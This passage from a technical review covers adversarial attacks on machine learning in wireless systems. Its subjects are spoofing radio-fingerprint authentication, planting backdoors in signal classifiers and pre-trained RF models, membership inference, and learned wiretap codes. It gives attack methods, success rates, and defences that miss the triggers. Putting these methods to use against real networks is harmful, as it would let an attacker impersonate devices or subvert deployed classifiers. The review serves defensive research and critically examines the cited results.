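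Sagduyu and colleagues applied the GAN attack to a simulated 5G base station that authenticates phones by their signals before giving them access to a network slice, a virtual network reserved for one type of service. The attack succeeded 60.6% of the time at an SNR of −3 dB, 66.6% at 0 dB and 90.0% at 3 dB. They say replay could not perform as well, but they report no test of it.

The base station's network had learned to distinguish one phone's signals from random noise, and did so without error. But a network that had only learned to recognize 5G signals, which any 5G phone sends, could have scored the same, and the experiment included no second phone to test whether the network could tell phones apart. The results may therefore show only that a GAN can generate something resembling 5G.

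As a defence, the base station deliberately refuses a few genuine requests, so that the attacker learns from wrong answers. It refuses those it classifies as genuine with the highest confidence, since these mislead the attacker most. The phone can then try again. Refusing 1% reduced the attack's success from 90.0% to 68.2%, and refusing 5% reduced it to 59.4%. Refusing more did not help further, so most fake requests still got through. (The text gives the SNR for this test as −3 dB, but the success rate without the defence matches the result at 3 dB.)

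### Misidentifying a device and passing as one

An attack on radio fingerprinting may aim to make the receiver identify a transmitter as any wrong device, or as a specific one the attacker has chosen. In a December 2025 study, Ma and colleagues measured both using recordings of 20 LoRa devices. They divided the devices into two groups of ten and recorded them in an office with one software-defined radio, two metres away with a clear line of sight. Three types of neural network identified the first group's packets with over 92% accuracy.

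An attacker with full knowledge of a convolutional network made it misidentify 87.2% of packets with the one-step gradient attack and 96.2% with projected gradient descent. The power needed is uncertain. Ma and colleagues give a PSR of −54 dB for both figures, but they also report a lower rate, 94.8%, for projected gradient descent at the higher PSR of −30 dB, which conflicts with their statement that success rises with power.

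Making every packet appear to come from one chosen device took much more power. The network attributed 21.3% of packets to the target at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB. These percentages include the target's own packets, which would be a tenth of the total if all ten devices sent equally often.

Universal perturbations fall between these two aims, because they give an attacker a consistent false identity but don't let the attacker choose it. As their power rises, the network comes to attribute every packet to the same device. The share of misidentified packets levels off at 90%, because the network still identifies that device's own packets correctly.

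In the most demanding test, the attacker used different devices and a different type of network from the target's, and started late within each packet. At −18 dB, the perturbation still made the convolutional network misidentify 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion), while Gaussian noise of equal power caused almost no errors. A perturbation also remained about as effective on recordings from later days. Success varied more with the choice of substitute network, from 49.4% to about 90% across the combinations tested.

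These attacks change the apparent identity of packets sent by legitimate devices, but none of the tests does this for packets from an outsider's radio, as an intruder would need to. Ma and colleagues also added the perturbation directly to the network's input, a spectrogram that compares neighbouring time slices to cancel out the channel. A signal added at the antenna would change the spectrogram in a more complicated way, so their PSR does not show how much power a transmitter would need.

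### Copying a chosen device's hardware

In *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026), the attacker sends new packets from its own radio. The attacker estimates the target's hardware defects and builds them into a signal that can carry any data. The method works with Bluetooth Low Energy, which encodes bits as small shifts in frequency. The attacker describes each device by eight numbers, including its frequency offset, the mismatch between its I and Q parts, and the error in the size of its frequency shifts.

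The attacker never knows the true values of these numbers, so it trains the estimator without them. A network takes in a recorded signal and outputs eight values, and a fixed formula rebuilds the signal from those values and the decoded bits. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and recorded signals. The attack reuses the eight values with different bits. An optional second stage, HWE+, refines the result with small gradient steps on a surrogate classifier.

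Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested imitation on 31 identical development boards. With 12 devices enrolled, over 97% of the imitation signals passed as the chosen device when fed directly into the victim's classifier, although the attacker had used its own receiver and had no access to the victim's. With all 31 enrolled, success fell to between 39.6% and 50.3%, compared with about 3% by chance. Among so many similar boards, several have nearly the same defects, which also makes genuine devices harder to tell apart.

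Earlier methods failed under these conditions. Projected gradient descent reached about 63% only with access to the classifier and a large perturbation, which corrupted 14.6% of the bits. A receiver might accept the sender of such a packet but be unable to read the message.

They then transmitted the signals through a cable, across 1.5 metres with a clear line of sight, around a metal sheet, and across 7 metres in a room with many reflections. The attack succeeded less often as the SNR fell. The attacker's radio adds its own defects, including a frequency error of about 870 Hz. Correcting for these in advance raised the success rate by up to 20%, close to the results without transmission. The measured error also includes the effect of the victim's receiver, which a real attacker would have to estimate in some other way.

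The victim's classifier could not reject a signal and had to assign each one to an enrolled device. Of the inputs tested, the rate of change of the signal's phase made the classifier most accurate on genuine devices and hardest to attack. But the attacker had refined its signals against a classifier that used raw samples, so an attack designed for the phase-based input might do better.

Classifier inputs that change little with the channel can also help an attacker. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) again pair an adversary transmitter with a receiver that has a copy of the victim's classifier. Both classifiers use the logarithm of the signal's power spectrum minus its average over frequency. If this input is the same at different locations, the adversary receiver does not have to be near the victim. In simulations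 with ten devices that differed only in I/Q mismatch, over 95% of the adversary's signals passed as the chosen device under most conditions. Imitating raw samples failed. A GAN also failed because its discriminator quickly became too good to give useful feedback.

Subtracting the average removes the channel's effect only if the channel weakens all frequencies equally, but reflections weaken some more than others. With no direct path, the attack still succeeded 97.4% of the time in one indoor model, but only 0.2% in another and 12.4% in a model of a moving vehicle. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui tried the same attack on their Bluetooth recordings, it worked only if the attacker had full access to the victim's receiver and classifier.

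Fingerprinting may be the only protection available for many older satellites, which lack cryptography and cannot be upgraded cheaply. In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that authenticates Iridium satellites by the header of each message. They connected two software-defined radios through a channel emulator and reshaped a replayed header before transmitting it. This partly removed the traces of the attacker's own radio and allowed them to spoof the satellite. An optimised jamming signal 30 dB below the satellite's was enough to cause a 50% error rate, though the attacker needed the network's weights.

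### What stops an imitator

A defender can make imitation harder. A second antenna helps in Shi and colleagues' simulation, and refusing to answer repeated failed attempts removes the feedback that Karunaratne and colleagues' attacker needs. The defender can also train a detector on imitations. Smailes and colleagues found that the discriminator from their spoofing GAN detected spoofed and replayed messages with high accuracy, even from radios it had not encountered before. It needed genuine examples from only one transmitter, so it could protect a single satellite.

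A changing channel is less dependable as protection. It weakened the attack when Shi and colleagues moved the transmitter after training, and when Xu and colleagues removed the direct path. But it also changes the genuine device's signal, so an authenticator that relies on the channel will start to reject that device. An authenticator that ignores the channel loses this protection and depends on hardware traces, which Albousayri and Hamdaoui copied.

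Cryptographic authentication above the physical layer avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the signal looks like. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from each message, and the receiver checks the tag. An attacker who copies the waveform perfectly but lacks the key cannot produce a valid tag for a new message, and the receiver can detect a replayed message by checking a counter inside it. 5G phones already prove that they hold a secret key stored on the SIM, so an attacker who passed Sagduyu and colleagues' signal check would still need that key. An operator can also replace a stolen key, but changing a copied hardware trace requires replacing the radio.

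## What can an attacker do through the training data, or learn about it?

An attacker with access to the training data can poison it to change what the network learns, whereas an imitator has to match what a trained network has already learned. Without that access, an attacker who can observe the network in operation may still use membership inference to find out which signals were in its training data.

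### How a backdoor gets into a network

Poisoning can make a network perform worse. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) consider a transmitter that listens briefly to the channel to predict when it will be free. The attacker transmits during this listening period, so the transmitter records false measurements and later retrains on them. The attacker needs only a radio, but the victim may notice that it is making worse decisions.

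A backdoor is harder to notice. If a share ρ of the training examples carries a trigger and a false label, training minimises

(1 − ρ) · L_clean + ρ · L_trigger

where L_clean is the average loss on ordinary signals and L_trigger is the average loss on those with the trigger. A large network can make both small by classifying ordinary signals correctly and associating the trigger with the false label. Developers who test it on ordinary signals measure only the first term, so the network seems fine.

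Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, introduced this attack for modulation classifiers. Their trigger is a small rotation of the signal's phase. They rotated some 16-QAM examples, labelled them 8PSK and trained a convolutional network on the result. Poisoning 100 examples, a tenth of the total, made the network label over 90% of rotated 16-QAM signals as 8PSK. Even with 400 poisoned examples, accuracy on clean signals stayed close to normal.

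The attacker does not need to know the channel, but the channel's phase has to be fairly stable. If the channel rotates every signal by a random angle, the attacker's extra rotation only produces another random angle and no longer works as a trigger.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried three defences:

- Rotating the training examples at random reduced accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, and rotating the test signals as well reduced it to 37%. This suggests that the classifier relied on absolute phase.
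- A statistical test for outliers in the network's last hidden layer missed the attack when only 48 examples per label carried the trigger.
- Projecting that layer's activations onto two or three dimensions separated clean from poisoned examples with over 98% accuracy, with 80 poisoned. But they drew the boundary with a classifier trained on examples already marked as clean or poisoned, and a real defender would not have those marks.

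### Amplifier distortion as the trigger

Salmi and Bogucka replaced the rotation with the clipping distortion of the transmitter's power amplifier, in work presented at a 2025 conference and posted in March 2026. In their simulation, the attacker raises samples with amplitudes between 0.9A and A, where A is the clipping limit, and relabels them as the target modulation.

With 5% of the OFDM symbols poisoned and an SNR of 8 dB, the network assigned the target label to about 95% of signals containing the trigger. The rotation attack had to poison 12% of the symbols to do as well, and another earlier attack had to poison 15%. The success rate stayed above 92% at SNRs from −8 to 10 dB, and accuracy on clean signals stayed within about 2% of an unpoisoned network's.

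Three standard defences failed.

| Defence | What it looks for | Result for the amplifier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A label that an unusually small added pattern can produce, with an anomaly index above 2 | Index between 0.92 and 1.13 for every label |
| STRIP | Signals that keep the same label when deliberately disturbed, shown by low entropy | Average entropy 1.81 with the trigger, 1.83 without |
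| Activation clustering | Separate groups in the network's internal activations, with a score above 0.4 | Score of about 0.07 |

Salmi and Bogucka explain that Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed pattern, which clipping does not add, and that clipping resembles the distortion amplifiers normally cause. They leave developing their own defence to future work.

The success rates are hard to reconcile with such a weak trigger. OFDM samples are roughly Gaussian, so with A set 3 dB above the signal's average power, about 6% of samples, or ten of the 160 in a symbol, lie between 0.9A and A. Clipping changes each of these by at most 0.1A, so the trigger is at least 29 dB weaker than the signal. Even a detector given the exact trigger could separate triggered from clean symbols only about 79% of the time at an SNR of 8 dB, and 55% at −8 dB.

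The triggers added at test time may have been stronger than the distortion, since the attacker estimates them with a neural network. Or the poisoned network may assign many noisy signals to the target modulation with or without a trigger. Salmi and Bogucka do not report how often the network assigns clean signals to that modulation, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), by Salmi and Bogucka, describes a second attack, for an attacker who has the training data but doesn't know the model. The attacker puts the trigger in the part of the signal that most affects the classifier's decision. The attack's success rate rose from 68.7% at an SNR of −16 dB to 80.3% at 16 dB. Two earlier attacks reached 22.7% and 41.4% at −16 dB.

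The same three defences detected one of those earlier attacks, so they can work against cruder triggers. They missed the new attack, but its reported Neural Cleanse range and STRIP results match those of the amplifier attack. The simulations differ, so it is unclear whether the two sets of results were measured separately.

### Triggers sent by radio, and triggers in the channel itself

Backdoors also work on links that send images or their meaning. *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022) put triggers in the input of the encoder or decoder, and the attacks were more successful as the share of poisoned data and the SNR increased.

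*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the trigger to the received signal. In the simulation, two senders transmit images at the same time to one receiver, which rebuilds and classifies both. The attacker transmits a fixed random waveform during training and again after it. This makes the receiver assign one sender's images to a chosen class, while the other sender's images receive that label only about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Without the trigger, average accuracy falls by only 0.07%.

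If the waveform arrives at a different time offset from the one used in training, the attack's success drops to near chance. Training with random offsets largely prevents this drop. With ten possible offsets and a trigger 10 dB below the signal, the attack kept about 92% of its success.

Sagduyu and colleagues describe the trigger as injected over the air, but the poisoned training steps also replace the correct label with one the attacker chose. A waveform can't change a label, so the attacker still needs some control over training. Their defence is to train on other random waveforms with the correct labels, so the developer doesn't need to know the attacker's waveform.

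*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that needs no transmitted trigger. The attacker trains a DeepJSCC link that works normally on ordinary channels but outputs an image of the attacker's choice when the fading or noise power changes in a particular way. The attack succeeded almost every time in simulation, but it requires full control of training, and a customer could discover the backdoor by testing the link on a wide enough range of channels.

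### Deciding whether a signal was in the training set

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*, simulated a base station that uses radio fingerprinting to decide which devices may use a service. Its network receives the phase and power of a signal for 16 bits, or 32 numbers in all. It trained on 8,000 signals, half of them QPSK signals from three authorised devices and half BPSK signals from others. The attacker proceeds in three steps:

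1. It records devices' signals and notes which devices the base station then serves.
2. It trains a surrogate classifier on 1,000 of these recordings. This classifier reached almost 100% accuracy.
3. It trains an inference model m(X, Ŷ), which takes a signal X and the surrogate's label Ŷ and estimates the probability that the base station trained on that signal.

Training the inference model means maximising

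½ · E_members[log m] + ½ · E_non-members[log(1 − m)]

where E is an average over signals known to be in the training set (members) or outside it. The attacker therefore has to know some of the training signals already, perhaps from listening while the operator collected them.

The attack was right 88.62% of the time when authorised devices had an SNR of 10 dB, and 77.01% at 3 dB. Half of the non-members came from unauthorised devices sending QPSK, which the training set did not include. An attacker who rejected only those signals and called everything else a member would be right 75% of the time. At 3 dB, the attack therefore did barely better than recognising unfamiliar devices, but at 10 dB it could also reject most new signals from authorised devices.

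Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the network learns details that hold only for the training examples, which here could include the signal strength where the operator recorded a device. If training signals and later signals had the same distribution and the network memorised nothing, the best possible estimate of the probability of membership would be 0.5 for every signal. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) likewise finds that a model reveals more about membership the longer it trains.

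But overfitting by the base station's network may explain little of the result. The attacker learns only whether that network accepted a device, and the network was almost always right. The inference model also receives the signal, so it can learn directly how the training signals differed from later ones. The attack's success rate fell to 71.71% when only power distinguished authorised from other QPSK devices, and to 62.83% when only phase did.

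A positive answer suggests that the operator trained on signals from a device with certain hardware, received over a certain radio path. Phase depends on both, and power depends strongly on the path. An attacker could try to reproduce these features to gain access. But this attacker has watched which devices received service and already knows which are authorised, so it mainly learns about the conditions under which the operator recorded their signals.

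### The 2021 attack and its defence

Shi and Sagduyu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning*, added a test in which the training set covered 20 devices and all non-member signals came from another device in a different place. The base station sends each device its classification scores, and the attacker overhears them. The attack correctly judged whether a signal was in the training data 97.88% of the time. This shows that the attack can recognise a device the network was not trained on, which is easier than telling a training signal from a new signal of the same device.

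To defend itself, the base station trains its own copy of the attack and slightly changes the scores until the copy's output is close to 0.5. The highest score stays highest, so the base station's decision doesn't change. The attack's accuracy fell to 50% because it classified every signal as a member. In the original setting, where some non-members came from authorised devices, the defence reduced the attack's accuracy by only about 5%.

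The attacker did not retrain on the altered scores, so the fall to 50% may overstate the protection. A simpler defence is to encrypt the scores or not send them. The attack is also sensitive to how each signal is received. When Shi and Sagduyu averaged the attack's outputs over slightly altered versions of each signal, the share of members it identified fell from 86% to 54%.

All these tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, which flatters the attack. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, recommend calculating how many positive answers would be correct if members were rarer:

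precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Here p is the share of signals that are members, TPR is the share of members the attack recognises, and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. For the 88.62% result, TPR is 0.857 and FPR is 0.085. If one signal in ten is a member, only 53% of the signals the attack calls members really are. If one in a hundred is a member, that share falls to 9%.

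Jebreel and colleagues reviewed attacks on classifiers for images, text and tables, not radio signals. In 27 of the 37 tests with enough information to judge, the model was more than ten percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. No attack was both reliable and computationally practical against a competitive model without such overfitting.

### Who could carry out these attacks

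An attacker needs influence over training to plant a backdoor, if only briefly. Membership inference requires long observation and some known training signals, but it doesn't require changing anything. How easily an attacker can get either kind of access depends on who trains the model.

If a vendor trains the model, an outsider has little chance of planting a backdoor by radio. The vendor's employees, its data suppliers and the contractors who train its models are more likely to plant one. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also mention that developers may start from an infected model, and that an attacker may tamper with the hardware that runs the classifier.

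*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a pre-trained model. The attacker retrains a public fingerprinting model to respond to eight noise-like triggers, then offers it for download as an improved version. The victim trains a classifier on top of it, using data the attacker never sees. In tests on recordings of real Wi-Fi and LoRa devices, the triggers caused errors in 73% to 99% of cases, and accuracy on clean signals usually fell by less than one percentage point. Retraining some of the model's layers on clean data mostly failed to remove the backdoor. This is the most plausible of the backdoors described here, because the attacker needs no access to the victim's systems before using the triggers. But the tests used stored recordings, so they did not show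 that the triggers survive transmission.

Membership inference is less useful against a vendor's model. If the vendor trained it on simulated signals or laboratory devices, learning whether a signal was in the training data reveals little about customers.

An operator that trains a model at its own site is more exposed to membership inference because it has few devices, often in fixed positions, and a nearby attacker can listen for months. A backdoor would usually still require an insider who can change labels, unless the system labels its own data from what happens on the air, which an attacker with a radio can influence.

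Joint training lets an attacker tamper with a model through the devices that help train it. *DROP* (2025) points out that poisoning is harder to detect in federated learning because the server receives model updates but not the data behind them. The difficulty for the attacker is controlling enough devices. *Security and Privacy of 6G Federated Learning-enabled Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Vo, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2024) reports that controlling 20% of the devices can reduce accuracy by 30% to 80%, but that the effect is often negligible at a more realistic 0.1% to 1%. With a million devices per square kilometre, 1% would be 10,000 devices. A backdoor might need fewer, since it doesn't have to change how the model handles ordinary signals.

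Vo and colleagues suggest that jamming could corrupt many devices' measurements without the attacker taking over the devices, though the jammers they describe reach only 2 to 35 metres. Joint training also makes membership inference easier, because participants receive the model and don't have to build a surrogate. A dishonest server may be able to reconstruct training data from the updates that devices send.

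## Can a learned code keep a message secret from an eavesdropper?

A learned code can hide a message without a secret key, but only if the eavesdropper receives a noisier signal than the intended receiver. Researchers have trained such codes since 2018, so far only in simulation. The best results suggest that an eavesdropper learns roughly 0.001 bits of a one-bit secret. Most of these results depend on a neural network that stands in for the eavesdropper or estimates what she could learn, and a better network might extract more.

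### Secrecy from a noisier channel

The wiretap channel, which Aaron Wyner introduced in 1975, has a sender, a legitimate receiver and an eavesdropper, conventionally named Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice sends x, Bob receives y = x + n_B, and Eve receives z = x + n_B + n_E, which is Bob's signal with further noise. The secrecy capacity is the highest rate at which long codes let Bob decode reliably while Eve learns essentially nothing. In bits per real channel use, it is

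C_s = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ_B²) − ½ log₂(1 + P/(σ_B² + σ_E²))

where P is the signal power, σ_B² is Bob's noise power and σ_E² is the power of Eve's extra noise. The first term is the rate that Bob's channel supports, and the second is the rate that Eve's supports. If Bob has an SNR of 10 dB and Eve 0 dB, the secrecy capacity is 1.23 bits. It falls to 0.15 bits if Eve has 9 dB, and to zero if her channel is at least as good as Bob's.

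A learned constellation is not secret just because it looks unfamiliar. Rana, Chou and Kim (2026), in *Helper-Assisted Coding for Gaussian Wiretap Channels*, assume that Eve knows the encoders and the decoder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Wiretap Code Design*, list ways to get a decoder, including capturing a device and extracting its firmware. Eve could also train a decoder using a purchased transmitter, as Chi and colleagues' eavesdropper does. Even if she can only listen, she will see sixteen clouds of points once she has recorded enough signals from a 16-message code. She then only has to work out which cloud stands for which message, as in a simple substitution cipher.

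### A loss that clusters the codewords

Fritschek, Schaefer and Wunder (2018), in *Deep Learning for the Gaussian Wiretap Channel*, added a second decoder, Eve's, to an autoencoder link. They rejected the obvious loss, Bob's cross-entropy minus Eve's, because Eve's cross-entropy has no upper limit. If Eve's decoder gives the true message a probability of one in a million, her cross-entropy is 13.8, about five times that of a blind guess among sixteen messages. The encoder could therefore lower the loss most by making Eve's current decoder confidently wrong. But if that decoder always mistakes A for B and B for A, Eve can recover the message by swapping the two labels.

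Their replacement gives Eve a target that she can reach without learning the codeword. They group the codewords into clusters of equal size, using a version of the k-means algorithm, and minimise

L = −(1 − α) Σ s_i log ŝ_i − α Σ s̄_i log s̃_i

Here s_i is 1 for the codeword sent and 0 for the others, and ŝ_i and s̃_i are the probabilities that Bob's and Eve's decoders assign to codeword i. The target s̄_i divides the probability equally among the codewords in the correct cluster. The weight α sets the balance between reliability and secrecy.

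With four codewords per cluster, Eve's part of the loss is lowest, at 1.39, when she gives each codeword a probability of one quarter. If she gives 97% to the right codeword and 1% to each of the others, it rises to 3.46. The encoder can lower this loss by moving the codewords in a cluster closer together, until Eve confuses them but Bob can still tell them apart.

Training has four phases. Alice and Bob first learn an ordinary code, and Eve then learns to decode it. Next, the encoder learns the clustered code while Eve's decoder stays fixed. Finally, Bob's and Eve's decoders train again on the finished code, so that Eve's errors don't come from an outdated decoder.

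### Sixteen codewords for four secret messages

In the main simulation, Fritschek and colleagues used 16 codewords, each 32 channel uses long, in four clusters of four. Here the clusters are labelled A to D and the positions in each are numbered 1 to 4. Each of Alice's four possible secret messages corresponds to a position. To send message 3, she picks a cluster at random, say C, and transmits C3. Bob can distinguish all 16 codewords, so he recovers message 3. If Eve can tell only that the codeword came from cluster C, all four messages remain equally likely.

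Sixteen codewords could carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but four secret messages carry only 2. Alice chooses the other two bits at random, so the secret rate is 2/32 bits per channel use, half the code's full rate of 4/32. Rana and Chou (2022) point out in *Short Blocklength Wiretap Channel Codes via Deep Learning* that Bob recovers the random bits too, so Alice can use them to send an unprotected message. That message has to look random to Eve, because bits she can predict don't help hide the secret message.

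How much the random bits help follows from an identity that Zhang and colleagues use:

I(M; Z) = I(S; Z) − I(R; Z | M)

M is the secret message, R the random bits, S the codeword and Z what Eve receives. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The information Eve gets about the message equals the information she gets about the codeword, minus what she would learn about the random bits if she already knew the message. Two random bits can therefore hide at most two bits of the information she gets about the codeword.

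If Eve always recognises the cluster, the two random bits hide nothing. She learns only those two bits from the cluster, so what she learns about the message depends on how well she can distinguish positions within it. Alice could hide the message just as well by always using cluster A. Yet the clustered loss encourages the encoder to keep the clusters recognisable.

Codeword spacing alone gives little secrecy at the noise levels in this simulation. Fritschek and colleagues trained with an SNR of 10 dB for Bob and added extra noise for Eve at an SNR of 7 dB, which leaves her with about 5 dB. (The caption to their results gives 17 dB for the extra noise.) Eve's noise then has 1.7 times the amplitude of Bob's. If Alice spaces two codewords so that Bob confuses them 0.1% of the time, the best decoder for Eve confuses them only about 4% of the time. If Alice moves them close enough for Eve to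 err 40% of the time, Bob errs 33% of the time. A useful code at these noise levels needs many more random bits, arranged so that Eve cannot separate their effect from the message's.

### Error rate, cross-entropy and mutual information

Many studies measure secrecy by Eve's bit error rate and treat a rate of 50% as perfect secrecy. Nooraiepour and Rezaei Aghdam (2020), in *Learning End-to-End Codes for the BPSK-constrained Gaussian Wiretap Channel*, object that the error rate does not measure how much information she has. Suppose Eve has narrowed a five-bit message down to 10110 or its opposite, 01001. If she guesses between them, she gets each bit wrong half the time, even though she has learned four of the message's five bits of information.

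Cross-entropy takes Eve's confidence into account, but it still describes one decoder. For any decoder she might use,

I(M; Z) ≥ H(M) − (that decoder's average cross-entropy)

where H(M) is the length of a random message in bits. A decoder that performs well proves that the signal leaks at least a certain amount. A decoder that performs badly proves nothing. If Eve's network has a cross-entropy of two bits on a two-bit message, the leakage could still be anything from zero to two bits. Her network may be too small, may have trained too briefly or may have settled on a poor solution. Her error rate has the same limitation, because it gives only an upper limit on the error rate of the best decoder.

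The mutual information I(M; Z) is hard to calculate, but it limits what any decoder can learn, including decoders that nobody has invented yet. It is also easy to interpret for a one-bit secret. If the leakage is 0.22 bits, no decoder can guess the secret correctly more than 77% of the time. The limit is 59% at 0.022 bits and 52% at 0.001 bits.

### An eavesdropper that could not learn

Nooraiepour and Rezaei Aghdam criticised a 2019 design by Besser and colleagues for giving Eve no ability to learn. The criticism doesn't apply to Fritschek and colleagues, who retrained Eve's decoder at the end. The main weakness of Besser and colleagues' design is the approximation of the mutual information that they trained their encoder to reduce. An accurate approximation would have accounted for any eavesdropper, trained or not, but one version was too loose to guide training well and the other worked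 only at low SNR.

Nooraiepour and Rezaei Aghdam trained an Eve alongside Alice and Bob, and estimated the leakage with MINE, or mutual information neural estimation. MINE trains a network U to give high scores to messages paired with the signals they produced, and low scores to randomly shuffled pairs. It then uses

I(M; Z) ≥ E_matched[U] − log E_shuffled[e^U]

where E is an average over the pairs. They compared encoders for five secret bits in 16 BPSK symbols, with an Eb/N0 of 10 dB for Bob and −2 dB for Eve. An encoder without random bits leaked about 0.7, and Eve got 26% of the bits wrong. With 11 random bits, the leakage was about 0.02 and Eve's error rate exceeded 49%.

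The first figure shows how hard such estimates are to check. If Eve reads five random bits with a 26% error rate, she must have at least 0.87 bits of information about them. An estimate of 0.7 is therefore too low if the unit is bits, but possible if the unit is nats (based on natural logarithms), because 0.7 nats is about 1.0 bit.

Secrecy also made the link less reliable. Five secret and 11 random bits fill all 16 BPSK symbols, so the code has no redundancy left to correct errors. A longer version, with 13 random bits and 24 symbols, leaked less than 0.01, but up to 3% of Bob's bits were wrong.

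*Dual MINE-based Neural Secure Communications under Gaussian Wiretap Channel* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) trains the encoder without the decoders. It uses one estimator for Bob's channel and one for Eve's, and trains the encoder to increase the estimate for Bob and reduce the estimate for Eve. Eve's error rate stayed high whether she trained her own decoder or used Bob's. But training the encoder requires samples of the signal at Eve's antenna, which a silent listener would not provide.

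### Why the estimates may be too low

MINE also gives only a lower bound on the leakage, while guaranteeing secrecy requires an upper bound, as Fritschek, Schaefer and Wunder (2021) note in *Reinforce Security*. An encoder trained against MINE may learn to lower the estimate without reducing the actual leakage to Eve.

In *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design*, Heerklotz, Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested conventional codes of up to 255 bits, with and without a hashing step for secrecy. They found that MINE and an earlier upper-bound method, CLUB, significantly underestimated the leakage, especially with hashing and codes much longer than 16 bits. The underestimation was clearest where an ordinary decoder made few errors, because the true leakage there must have been high.

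CLUB's estimate of leakage can be too low, because it is an upper bound only if CLUB's network models the signal closely enough. Heerklotz and colleagues' own estimator is a variant of CLUB and has the same limitation. Its estimates sometimes exceeded the amount of information in the message, and the researchers capped them at that amount.

For the short codes in these studies, a neural estimator is often unnecessary. If a code has 4,096 codewords and the noise is Gaussian, the probability of any received signal given a message is an average of known bell curves, one for each codeword that the message can produce. Researchers can simulate transmissions, calculate log₂[p(z|m)/p(z)] for each one and average the results. This requires 4,096 distance calculations per signal and no training. Zhang and colleagues used a similar calculation to check their estimates for a code with eight codewords.

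### Separate layers for reliability and secrecy

Rana and Chou don't ask one network to provide both reliability and secrecy. An autoencoder, trained only for reliability, carries q bits in n channel uses. Before encoding, a hash-based layer combines k secret bits m with q − k random bits b:

v = s⁻¹ ⊙ (m‖b)

Here ‖ joins the two strings, ⊙ is multiplication in a finite field with 2^q elements, and s is a public seed. Bob decodes v, multiplies it by s and keeps the first k bits. Each secret message therefore corresponds to 2^(q−k) codewords. Designers can choose a new seed for a different eavesdropper without retraining the autoencoder.

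When the code sent seven bits in eight channel uses without a secrecy layer, Eve learned 1.55 bits, an average of 22% of each bit. When one of the seven bits was secret and the other six were random, she learned 2.2% of the secret bit. The table gives Rana and Chou's MINE estimates of the leakage for a one-bit secret.

| Channel uses | SNR for Bob / Eve | Bob's error rate | Estimated leakage (bits) |
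|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 / −5 dB | 0.003% | 0.353 |
| 4 | 9 / −5 dB | 0.014% | 0.088 |
| 8 | 9 / −5 dB | 0.040% | 0.022 |
| 16 | 9 / −5 dB | 0.084% | 0.001 |
| 32 | 0 / −15 dB | 0.54% | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0 / −15 dB | 0.0015% | 0.012 |
| 128 | 0 / −15 dB | 0.00002% | 0.002 |

Rana and Chou report that the design by Besser and colleagues leaked 15% of the message with 16 channel uses. Their own 16-use code protects the message much better because it has 13 random bits, while Eve's channel can carry only about 3 bits over those 16 uses. The leakage rises between 32 and 64 uses because the codes for both lengths have seven random bits, but the longer one gives Eve twice as many samples.

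The results for 32 or more uses are less certain, because they combine MINE with hashing at the lengths where Heerklotz and colleagues found underestimates. But their tests used secrets of many bits, and a single bit may be easier to estimate. All of these codes have at most 4,096 codewords, so direct calculation could settle the question.

The main limit is that Bob needs an SNR 14 or 15 dB higher than Eve's. If the two have similar equipment in open space, Eve must be at least five times as far from Alice as Bob is. Eve could remove most or all of Bob's advantage by using a directional antenna with 14 dB of gain. Alice also sends only one secret bit in up to 128 channel uses.

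### When Eve's channel is better or unknown

Rana and colleagues add a second transmitter, called a helper, for cases where Eve receives Alice's signal as clearly as Bob does. The helper sends an ordinary message at the same time as Alice. Bob decodes the helper's message first, subtracts its signal from what he received, and then decodes Alice's message. Eve receives the helper less clearly than Bob does, so she has more difficulty removing its interference.

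With a helper six times as powerful as Alice and 24 channel uses, Bob misread the secret bit 0.55% of the time. The estimated leakage was 0.31 bits when Eve received Alice's signal as strongly as Bob did, which would let her guess the bit correctly up to about 81% of the time. The leakage fell to 0.022 bits when Eve received Alice's signal at a fifth of that power. In both cases, Eve's channel from the helper had 30% of the gain of Bob's, so the method still relies on Eve having a worse channel than Bob, though now from the helper rather than from Alice.

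Alice may not have a mathematical model of the channel. In their 2021 work, Fritschek and colleagues trained the clustered code without one, using reinforcement learning as Karunaratne and colleagues did for their imitator. Alice needs only a loss value for each randomly changed codeword. The method still requires a stand-in decoder with the same noise level as Eve's, so Alice has to know or guess that level.

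They conclude that the code is secure because Eve's error rate stays high however much Bob's SNR improves. But they gave Eve a fixed amount of extra noise, which limits her SNR and largely explains why her error rate levels off. They also say that the message determines the cluster and the random bits determine the codeword inside it. Taken literally, this would let Eve read the message whenever she recognised the cluster, even if she got the exact codeword wrong.

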